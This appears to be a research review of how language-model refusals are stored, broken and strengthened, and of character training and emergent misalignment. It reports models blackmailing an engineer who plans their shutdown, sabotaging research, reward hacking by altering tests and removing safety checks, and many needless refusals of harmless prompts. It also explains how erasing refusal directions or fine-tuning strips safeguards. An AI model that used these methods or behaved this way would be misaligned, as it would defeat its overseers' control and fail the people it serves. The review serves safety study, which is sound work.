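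The separation may differ between models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the two directions are nearly at right angles in GPT-OSS (a cosine of 0.16). Across the four models it compares, refusal seems to depend on harmfulness in two and on broader moral content in a third, and the result for the fourth is unclear.

Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness signal returns while a model is writing a harmful answer, even if the jailbreak hid it at first. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that the signal gets stronger further into the answer, though it shows clearly only at the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. So even models with shallow safety have the information they would need to stop partway, but their training hasn't connected it to a refusal.

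### Broad coverage and a single point of failure

A shared core helps explain how a few thousand examples can produce refusals on so many topics. Anything that activates the core triggers a refusal, so the developer doesn't have to train refusals for fraud separately. Suppressing the core, however, weakens all of these refusals together. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that loosening a model's refusals in one category of harmful requests also loosened them in the others.

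Coalson and Hong call such a system fail-open, meaning that when part of it fails, the model complies. All six jailbreaks they tested reduced the activity of the refusal direction, by up to 83%. The other directions researchers have found in ordinary models do not act as backups, since erasing a single direction is still enough to disable refusal. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) held the refusal direction at its normal level while models received jailbreak prompts that had previously succeeded. The four attacks they tested mostly stopped working.

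Different kinds of refusal are only partly coupled, though. Joad and colleagues erased each of their 11 refusal directions in three models. In 27 of the 33 cases, the model then answered less than a quarter of the prompts it had previously refused. When they erased a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal, the models answered 69.5% to 87.1%. How much refusal fails together therefore depends on whether a change affects what the kinds of refusal share or only what is particular to one of them.

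### How well-meant fine-tuning erodes refusals

Nobody has to aim at the core for refusals to fail. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a study from September 2026, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on between 100 and 5,000 harmless examples from two general instruction datasets. They started from three versions of each model: the released one, one with 256 extra safety examples and one with about 10,000. They then measured the share of harmful requests that each model fulfilled. These are the results for one of the datasets, Alpaca:

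| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 extra | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 extra | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 extra | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 extra | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

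A perfect score before fine-tuning is a poor predictor of the score afterward. Both models with 256 extra safety examples started at 0%, but they ended up worse than the released versions when the researchers trained all the weights. Training LoRA adapters instead gave much better protection with 100 training examples, but the protection weakened as the training data grew.

One possible explanation is that a few of the harmless examples happen to conflict with refusal. Guo and colleagues tested this by using two existing methods to choose the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety. The Llama models still fulfilled between 52.7% and 70.6% of harmful requests. Choosing examples this way usually helped somewhat, but it didn't prevent refusal from collapsing.

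Their explanation is that safety training mainly teaches a model to connect its representation of harm to refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts the last part of this connection. In the final layer, the curvature for refusal (how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights) rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for answering science questions. The later layers still contained a signal for refusal, but a signal for compliance overtook it.

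The best evidence that the rest of the refusal mechanism survives fine-tuning is how easily refusals return. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples brought the share of harmful requests fulfilled back to 0%, and after fine-tuning on 5,000, 50 were enough. Two other tests are less convincing. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing, but that state almost determines the next token by itself. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate of harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in one Llama model, but Qi and colleagues got a similar effect in base models that had never had safety training, so this doesn't show that anything from safety training survived.

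The fine-tuning was also heavy enough to lower the models' general performance. After 100 examples with all weights trained, the released Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. After 5,000 examples it was 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A company would notice that such a model was broken. Qwen is more worrying because its score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7% after 100 examples, while its refusals mostly disappeared. The experiments cover two mid-sized models and mainly English text, so the figures may not carry over to the largest models.

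Fine-tuning a model on a harmless task can weaken its refusals. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarize dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while the same training left Gemma-1.1-7B at about 2%. Limiting how far the training could shift the first five tokens of Llama's answers kept its rate at 3.2%, with almost no loss in summary quality. This limit helps only if whoever runs the training applies it.

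### Refusals that reach further into the answer

The most direct remedy for shallow safety is to add the missing training examples, which are answers that begin with harmful content and then break off into a refusal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, with harmful openings of up to 100 tokens. They left out the opening half the time, and they also trained on harmless requests paired with the model's own original answers.

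When an answer already began with five harmful tokens, the training cut the share of harmful answers from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 such tokens, the share fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The model also became more resistant to attacks that the new examples did not imitate. On one benchmark, the success rate of an attack that adds an optimized string of text to the request fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. Later fine-tuning on harmless data weakened the model's safety less than it had without the new examples, but fine-tuning on harmful data still worked as an attack. In a general test of helpfulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

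That test is a poor measure of needless refusals. Coalson and Hong measured them with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. This kind of training cut the share of these requests that Llama3-8B answered from 98% to 26%, and the share that Gemma2-2B answered from 98% to 40%. Gemma2-9B still answered all of them, but its average attack success rate fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%, and its average accuracy on six general tests dropped from 67.5% to 51.4%. Only Qwen2.5-14B became clearly more resistant to attacks without becoming more cautious. All five models still answered at least 95% of ordinary requests, so the needless refusals mainly affect people whose harmless questions sound dangerous.

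Developers can also make refusals last beyond the first few tokens by changing the order of the training data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as much overall as standard preference training did, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens.

### Refusals trained while the refusal direction is suppressed

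ReFAT, the method of Yu and colleagues, applies the same idea to the model's internal states. For some of the harmful requests in training, it removes the refusal direction from those states and trains the model to refuse anyway, so the model has to learn to refuse without relying on that direction. The direction changes with the weights, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. ReFAT removes the direction only during training.

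Erasing the refusal direction in the original Llama3-8B gave an attack success rate of 53.3%. The rate was still 50.8% after ordinary refusal training on the same data, but 10.4% after ReFAT. For Gemma-7B, ReFAT lowered the rate from 92.8% to 18.8%. ReFAT also helped against jailbreaks that only change the prompt. For example, it lowered Llama3-8B's attack success rate from 29.9% to 11.5% against a jailbreak in which a second model keeps rewriting the request.

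The training had little measured effect on compliance with harmless requests. On 100 XSTest requests, compliance went from 97.2% to 97.6% for Llama3-8B, from 89.2% to 88.7% for Gemma-7B and from 92.4% to 88.4% for Mistral-7B. Ordinary refusal training lowered Mistral's compliance by the same amount. However, the training data included 150 other XSTest requests, so the models had already been trained on this kind of question.

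Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their comparison because they could not reliably reproduce its results. They tested a related method, DeepRefusal, which suppresses the refusal direction at random layers and positions and adds training examples of answers that start badly. It made four of the five models much more cautious, and Gemma2-2B's compliance on XSTest fell from 98% to 34%.

ReFAT also leaves the kind of gap that mismatched generalization predicts. Yu and colleagues looked at attacks that still succeeded against the ReFAT-trained Llama and found that many got it to respond in another language, such as Italian, or in informal English. They had computed the refusal direction from much plainer instructions, and they suggest using a more varied set.

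### Training that stores refusal differently

The training objective affects how a model stores refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compares imitating refusals, imitating refusals that follow written reasoning, and learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Plain imitation and preference training left similar refusal directions, while reasoning left a distinct one in all three models tested. Llama and Gemma were most vulnerable to role-play after plain imitation. Qwen resisted role-play under every objective but remained vulnerable to encoded requests. The two safer objectives also lowered general knowledge scores. On a sample of MMLU questions, Llama scored 35.5% after plain imitation, 31.5% with reasoning and 28.5% with preference training. The comparison is not quite even because preference training needed paired answers and so used a smaller set of 11,179 prompts.

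Chua and colleagues target the gap between recognizing harm and refusing. Let *p*(harm) and *p*(refusal) measure how closely the model's internal state matches each direction. On a harmful request, their method adds this penalty:

max(0, *m* − *p*(harm)) + max(0, *m* − *p*(refusal))

The penalty disappears only when both values reach the margin *m*. On a harmless request, a similar penalty pushes both values down to zero or below. The method applies the penalties to the request and to the first 32 tokens of the answer, so the model can still refuse later if a jailbreak hides the harm at first. Average attack success fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 on Qwen-2.5-7B, and both models refused fewer harmless requests than before. The method deliberately couples two steps of the same safeguard rather than separate safeguards. It defends against attackers who can only write prompts,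 not those who change the weights.

Coalson and Hong instead train a model to have backup refusal directions. Their method finds a refusal direction, suppresses it, and trains the model to refuse without it, then repeats this with the next direction while keeping all the earlier ones suppressed. After ten rounds on Llama3-8B, erasing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. When they suppressed only the latest direction in each round, erasing all ten raised it to 97%, because that model's refusal directions depended on one another.

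Their tests allow a comparison under the same conditions, with results averaged over five models. The attack figures cover six jailbreaks, and the last column uses 50 XSTest requests per model.

| Added training | Attack success rate | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 92.4% |
| Refusals deeper in the answer | 11.1% | 58.8% |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3% | 59.6% |
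| Backup refusal directions | 1.6% | 79.6% |

Backup directions did best on both measures, although their training data included the other 200 harmless XSTest requests, which probably helped. Compliance with the harmless test requests also fell unevenly, from 98% to 92% for Llama3-8B but from 100% to 76% for Gemma2-9B.

These backups all serve the same broad refusal behaviour, so a developer can let refusals generalize across topics without making them depend on a single direction, at least against attacks through the prompt. It is less clear what the later backups are. In Llama3-8B, the first five directions became active on harmful requests, but the last five hardly did. Coalson and Hong suspect that the model had begun to refuse through a nonlinear mechanism that their method of finding directions can't detect.

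## Training character and values

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Suppose a company has a model handle its email, and the model reads that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. In fictional scenarios like this one, models from several developers have sometimes resorted to blackmail.

With character training, developers hope to guide a model through situations like this, which no list of forbidden requests would cover.

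### What developers expect traits to do

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says that encouraging certain human-like qualities in them may be desirable. One reason to expect this to work is that language models learn from text by many people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) points out that someone may write formally at work and casually to friends while keeping the same values, so a model can predict text better if it can infer who is writing. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and post-training turns some of them into the assistant.

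Each training example may also carry information about what kind of character the assistant is. A model trained to be honest and considerate might refuse to write a scam email even if its training data never mentioned fraud.

Character training can generalize broadly only if good behaviours tend to occur together. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, looked for this pattern in OpenAI's models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. Models that did well on one alignment test tended to do slightly better on others. The rank correlation was weak but higher than chance would produce, averaging 0.11, where 1 would mean every test ranked the models in the same order.

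Their training experiment gives stronger evidence. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded 15 traits, such as honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separately built tests, and its average score was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the added conversations were only about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests about other things, such as cheating on coding tasks. Rewarding general helpfulness instead, in the original, varied set of conversations, produced no significant gain on any of the ten tests they checked, so the gains seem to come from rewarding the traits. One small drawback was that refusals in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

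### Open Character Training

AI companies have not published the full details of how they train character. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version and tried it on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They gave each model 11 personas in turn, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one devoted to human flourishing. The method has three steps:

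1. The researchers write a constitution, which here means about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona's constitution, for example, includes a willingness to tease users gently.
2. In distillation, a second model reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. Direct preference optimization then trains it to prefer the second model's answers to its own.
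3. In introspection, the model writes more training data itself. It produces 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as short biographies, and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Fine-tuning on these 12,000 texts teaches it details that the constitution leaves out.

A chatbot's description of its own personality corresponds only weakly to how people perceive it, so Maiya and colleagues measured character indirectly. They told a model to pick one of two traits and adopt it without revealing its choice, and a second model judged which trait it had picked. Training three models for the loving persona made their preferences among about 150 traits much more alike (the average rank correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.87). Training also made traits opposed to the wanted ones less common, although the constitutions describe only the wanted ones.

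To test whether a persona was more than a role, the researchers added instructions to drop any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the answer. Personas created only by a system prompt often disappeared. Steering vectors worked well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen, and the full training did best on average.

In a harder test, the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model wrote the next one when the user asked for more. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. When the models were trained with distillation alone, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84, so adding the introspective data helped them stay in character.

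These tests ask a model to drop its manner, which is easier to resist than pressure to act against a value, and they don't change its weights. Maiya and colleagues also used the method to train a "misaligned" persona that gives plausible but harmful advice, and an attacker with the weights could do the same. Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4% to 53.9% after this training, possibly because the persona's constitution encourages misleading answers.

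### Teaching the reasons for good conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's research into the blackmail problem. Nearly all of the safety training for the company's Claude 4 models consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. The researchers concluded that in unfamiliar situations, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction.

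Researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on various datasets and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional scenarios.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
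| More scenarios with reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of the right action, in situations much like the test, made surprisingly little difference. Adding reasons helped far more. Advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, worked as well as 28 times as much data about scenarios similar to the test, despite being much less like the test. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated audit than the models trained on the similar scenarios.

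The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without this step the misconduct rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmlessness and so encouraged similar behavior.

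The assistant didn't fully adopt the character taught by the constitution training. Before that training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Even afterward, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe. Values tied to a particular character could fail when a prompt or fine-tuning dataset changes which character the model takes itself to be.

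### Traits without examples of harm

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested a more extreme form of generalization. They trained models on only 66 statements about personality and no harmful requests. The models learned to agree with 45 statements, such as one about choosing words with care, and to disagree with the other 21, which express traits such as malice or flattery. During training, the researchers searched for changes to the model's internal states that would produce the wrong answer, and trained the model to answer correctly despite them.

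The success rates of six attack methods on Llama 3 8B fell from 12–27% to 0–6%. On harmful requests from six other datasets, the average failure rate fell from 6.9% to 2.6%. The effect depended on the content of the statements. One automated attack succeeded 26% of the time before any training, 6% after training with the right answers, and 38% after training with the answers reversed.

However, the trained model refused 97.3% of a set of harmless requests designed to look harmful, so some of its apparent good judgment may be a tendency to refuse anything that sounds suspicious. It still answered 99% of ordinary requests. The method also did little for Llama 2, where the strongest attack's success rate fell only from 40% to 34%. All of these attacks work through the prompt, so the results don't show whether the traits would survive a change to the weights.

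### Values from pretraining

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining, so some researchers have tried introducing values earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They varied only the training text about AI, then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios.

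A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action on 45% of test questions. Adding about 1% synthetic text about AIs that behave well lowered the rate to 9%, while removing most discussion of AI lowered it only to 31%. The synthetic texts covered situations like those in the questions, but the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions with no matching texts. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the ordinary model may have had little preference either way.

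The difference remained after ordinary post-training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the extra texts chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Adding the texts only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well as including them throughout. The extra texts lowered average scores on general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

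### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

Tice and colleagues gave their models descriptions of good AIs. Minder and colleagues instead added annotations in the assistant's own voice to the pretraining data. They used a classifier to find the harmful documents in a 500-billion-token collection, then annotated all of them and an equally large sample of harmless ones. The annotated documents made up about 10% of the collection.

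For each of these documents, another model wrote a short first-person reflection, based on a constitution and on the text up to that point. A marker before each reflection identifies the speaker as the assistant. The reflections show the model what the assistant thinks of the world the documents describe. They average 53 tokens and add only 0.55% to the training data.

The researchers trained five versions of a model with 3 billion weights:

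- one on ordinary text
- one without the harmful documents
- one with reflections from the start
- one with the same reflections only in the last stage of pretraining
- one with reflections at both times

All five then had identical post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant expresses the same persona.

The two versions with reflections from the start followed the constitution best. They also did better on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one dilemma, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must choose whether to report them or hide them so that patients keep access to the drug. The model with reflections from the start chose risky actions such as deception about 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model. Both versions with reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values,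 whereas the other three favoured learning and creativity.

Adding the reflections only in the last stage did not improve choices in the dilemmas. This seems to contradict Tice and colleagues, who found late training almost as effective. The two studies used different texts and tests, and either result may depend on those choices. Adding the reflections only in the last stage was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks, and all three versions with reflections resisted them better than the two without.

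The advantage of starting early also grew with scale. A model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, gained only about 2 points over the ordinary model in the dilemmas. This is promising, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Post-training still had to connect the assistant to the persona, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. The gain on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers matched the persona in the reflections. To check that the values came from pretraining, they removed every post-training conversation that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its normal rate on average, while the ordinary model never did.

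### Whether values are harder to remove than refusals

Minder and colleagues then erased the refusal direction from each model's internal states, and refusals broke down in all five versions. The versions trained with reflections lost the most resistance to jailbreaks, which the researchers suggest may be an instance of the alignment paradox. But those versions also started out the most resistant, so they had more resistance to lose. The versions with early reflections did worse than before on the constitution and the dilemmas but still did better than the others.

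The experiment shows that values and refusals are only partly coupled, so a model can lose one without losing the other. It does not establish the researchers' conclusion that values lie deeper than refusals, because the attack targeted refusal. If a model represents its values separately, they should survive that attack however deep they are. A fair comparison would also find and erase any directions that control values.

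Another of their tests is more convincing because it did not target refusal. They changed only the formatting that marks when the assistant is speaking. This broke refusals in every version but hardly changed values.

The third test was further training on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the attack success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. The models' values also weakened, although the versions with early reflections stayed ahead of the others. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training, equal to 5% of the chemistry data, attack success returned to about 2% and values mostly recovered, but an attacker would leave those examples out.

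The measurements may also exaggerate the difference between values and refusals. Small models often hedge or refuse when asked about a dilemma, so the researchers compared the probabilities the models assigned to fixed options. For most jailbreak tests, they had the models write five answers and counted an attack as successful if any was harmful. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being harmful, this method gives a success rate of 41%. A similarly small change in values would shift the probabilities slightly and might not change which option is most likely.

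A model may choose the honest option in a dilemma but abandon it when a user pushes back. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, used reinforcement learning to reward moral reasoning in Gemma-2-27B, then gave both the original and trained models prompts that assigned them a hostile persona. On a scale where 0 is most ethical, these prompts worsened the original model's average score by 0.162 and the trained model's by only 0.031. But a prompt to play a ruthless fictional character still worsened the trained model's score from 0.032 to 0.125. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on a test of moral judgments from 78.0% to 66.5%.

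A model's stated values can also differ from its behavior. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice. Some of the resulting models produced harmful answers while still identifying themselves as aligned AI systems, so testing only their stated values would not reveal the harmful behavior.

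### Trained character under harmful fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless material, such as chemistry lessons, is a mild test of whether a model's values last. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on secure and insecure code. Each model played a persona and rated the same statements several times. Harmless training mostly made the answers less steady, while harmful training more often changed the answers themselves. Of the ratings that varied, about 70% did so by a single point after training on secure code, while between 49% and 74% varied by two points or more after training on insecure code.

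Safety training that survives one kind of tampering may not survive another. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes safety training that withstood an attempt to suppress refusals but failed when the researchers fine-tuned the model with an adapter on 400 conversations, even when all of them were harmless.

Few researchers have tested trained character against harmful fine-tuning, and their results disagree. Tice and colleagues first trained their finished models on about 730 million more tokens of harmless data (Python code and multiple-choice questions), and the benefit of the texts about good AIs persisted. They then fine-tuned the models on a narrow set of harmful examples, either bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned, and none of the pretraining mixes gave consistent protection.

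Jagadeesh and colleagues found more resistance. They fine-tuned two models to give bad medical advice. One had already been trained on beneficial traits, and the other had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each model's scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after training on beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
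| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first two tests measure medical advice, which the fine-tuning targeted, and the other three measure how far the damage spread. If the result holds up, it is close to what a developer wants, because the good traits generalized widely but the later damage stayed fairly narrow. In the simple kernel account, both the traits and the damage would spread equally far.

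But the comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. Their earlier tests used a better comparison, a model with the same amount of ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also reports some resistance, from a method closer to Synthetic Persona Pretraining. The researchers pretrained a model with 1.7 billion weights on data interspersed with short judgments of whether the preceding text was safe. This lowered attack success after both harmless and adversarial fine-tuning. However, the method teaches a model to monitor its own output, which is narrower than teaching it a character. The paper also assumes that the attacker has access only to a fine-tuning service.

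None of these experiments shows what happens when someone tries to remove a particular value. An attacker who wanted a dishonest model would train it on dishonest answers, and the OpenAI results are least encouraging for such direct attacks. On HealthBench, training on beneficial traits reduced the damage only from 0.35 to 0.31.

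## How narrow fine-tuning can change a model's whole character

When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give bad medical advice, it also did worse on tests unrelated to medicine. This is an example of emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Developers of character training want a few good examples to have similarly wide effects.

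### Insecure code and its controls

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python and their answers. Each answer contained a security flaw that the user hadn't asked for and the assistant didn't mention. When asked questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave malicious advice, acted deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

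*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, describes the two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, so writing insecure code was not enough to cause the effect. It also seemed to matter that the user had not wanted insecure code.

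How often the model misbehaved depended heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the best-known figure, 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. The fairer estimate is 6%, the rate on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 20% rose to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

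### Why this is not just a loss of refusals

Loss of refusals and emergent misalignment can occur separately. A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, while an emergently misaligned model gives harmful answers to harmless requests.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, tested a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse. This model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time on the study's 44 test questions, but only in a few areas. About half of these answers recommended suicide to users who had asked about an ordinary problem. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on wrong advice, it became broadly misaligned, about as much as the ordinary GPT-4o did after the same training.

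In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, but saw no strong change in how it handled a standard set of harmful requests.

The effect also occurs outside code. Wang and colleagues generated correct and incorrect answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Fine-tuning on the correct datasets caused no misalignment, while every incorrect dataset caused more than insecure code did. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

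Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced the broad behaviour. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information than a written answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the broad behaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already has an internal representation of it.

### The persona account

On the persona account, that representation is of a kind of character. Some of the authors that a model learns to imitate in pretraining are malicious or reckless. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model imitate those authors more, because they are more likely than a conscientious assistant to write such answers. Their other habits then appear in the model's answers on other subjects.

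A made-up calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose a model initially gives a 1% share to a malicious author and 99% to a conscientious one. The malicious author leaves an unmentioned security flaw in half of all programs, and the conscientious one in 5%. Each flawed program multiplies the odds of the malicious author by 10. After two such programs the two authors are about equally likely, and after four the malicious one has a 99% share. If users ask for the flaw because they are teaching a class, both authors would supply it, so the odds don't change, which would explain the educational control. Gradient descent favours whatever makes the training answers more probable, though it doesn't literally apply this rule.

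Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state into simpler features. They tested each of the 1,000 features (out of 2.1 million) whose activity rose most after training on bad answers. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other strong features were related to sarcasm.

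A later OpenAI paper, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, reports that some other features become less active after bad fine-tuning, and that reactivating some of them realigns the model. Suppressing them in an aligned model often did little, so their loss seems to contribute to misalignment but not to be enough to cause it alone.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. When the original GPT-4o rated moral statements in character, 19% of its ratings were at either end of the scale. That share rose to 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code and to 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

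### Removing the persona and adding it

The best causal test of the persona account comes from Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B before any bad fine-tuning, whereas Wang and colleagues found their features by studying models that were already misaligned.

Nadaf had the model read the same answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with a prompt that described the speaker as careful. Since the answer was identical, the difference in the model's internal states came only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields and found that the main directions of difference overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. This small set of directions forms what Nadaf calls a persona subspace, and about 82% of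 it lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

Nadaf then removed the subspace from the internal states at every step of fine-tuning on bad data, or added it to the model that had never been fine-tuned. A judge model counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also reasonably coherent.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace removed from internal states during fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with no intervention, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
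| Same subspace removed from the weight gradients during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with no intervention |
| Subspace added to the untouched model | Up to 45.4% | 0.0% before, and still none with a random direction added |

The third result rose steadily with the dose, from 0.3% to 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. The second shows that blocking the obvious route in the weights doesn't help. Training apparently reached the same internal states through other changes to the weights. (That test trained fewer of the model's matrices than the first, which is why it has its own comparison.)

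The test's one serious weakness is that removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour in its training data. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may therefore have removed the model's ability to play any bad character, rather than something specific to the spread of misalignment. It doesn't seem to have worked by damaging the model's usual assistant character, because the rate was still 0.0% when Nadaf didn't remove the part of the subspace that overlaps with that character.

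The persona also matters more while misalignment is forming than afterwards. Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. These results all come from one model of moderate size, although Nadaf cites similar results from Drake and Eberstadt in models of two other sizes.

### Misconduct learned from reward hacking

In the experiments described so far, researchers deliberately trained models on bad answers. Developers can also do this by accident through reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded, for example by altering the tests its code is supposed to pass.

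In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in a realistic reinforcement learning set-up. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that had learned to hack their rewards became misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chats eliminated misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent, which a developer who tested only chats would have missed.

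OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues compared two copies of a model in the o3-mini family. One was trained with a weak grader and learned to cheat on about 80% of coding tasks, while the other was trained with a strict grader and almost never cheated. Neither gave any misaligned answers on the main test. But the cheating model was more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tool it needed, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its goal. Both behaviors resemble cheating on a test, so the misbehavior spread less widely than in the insecure-code experiment.

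### How common the effect is

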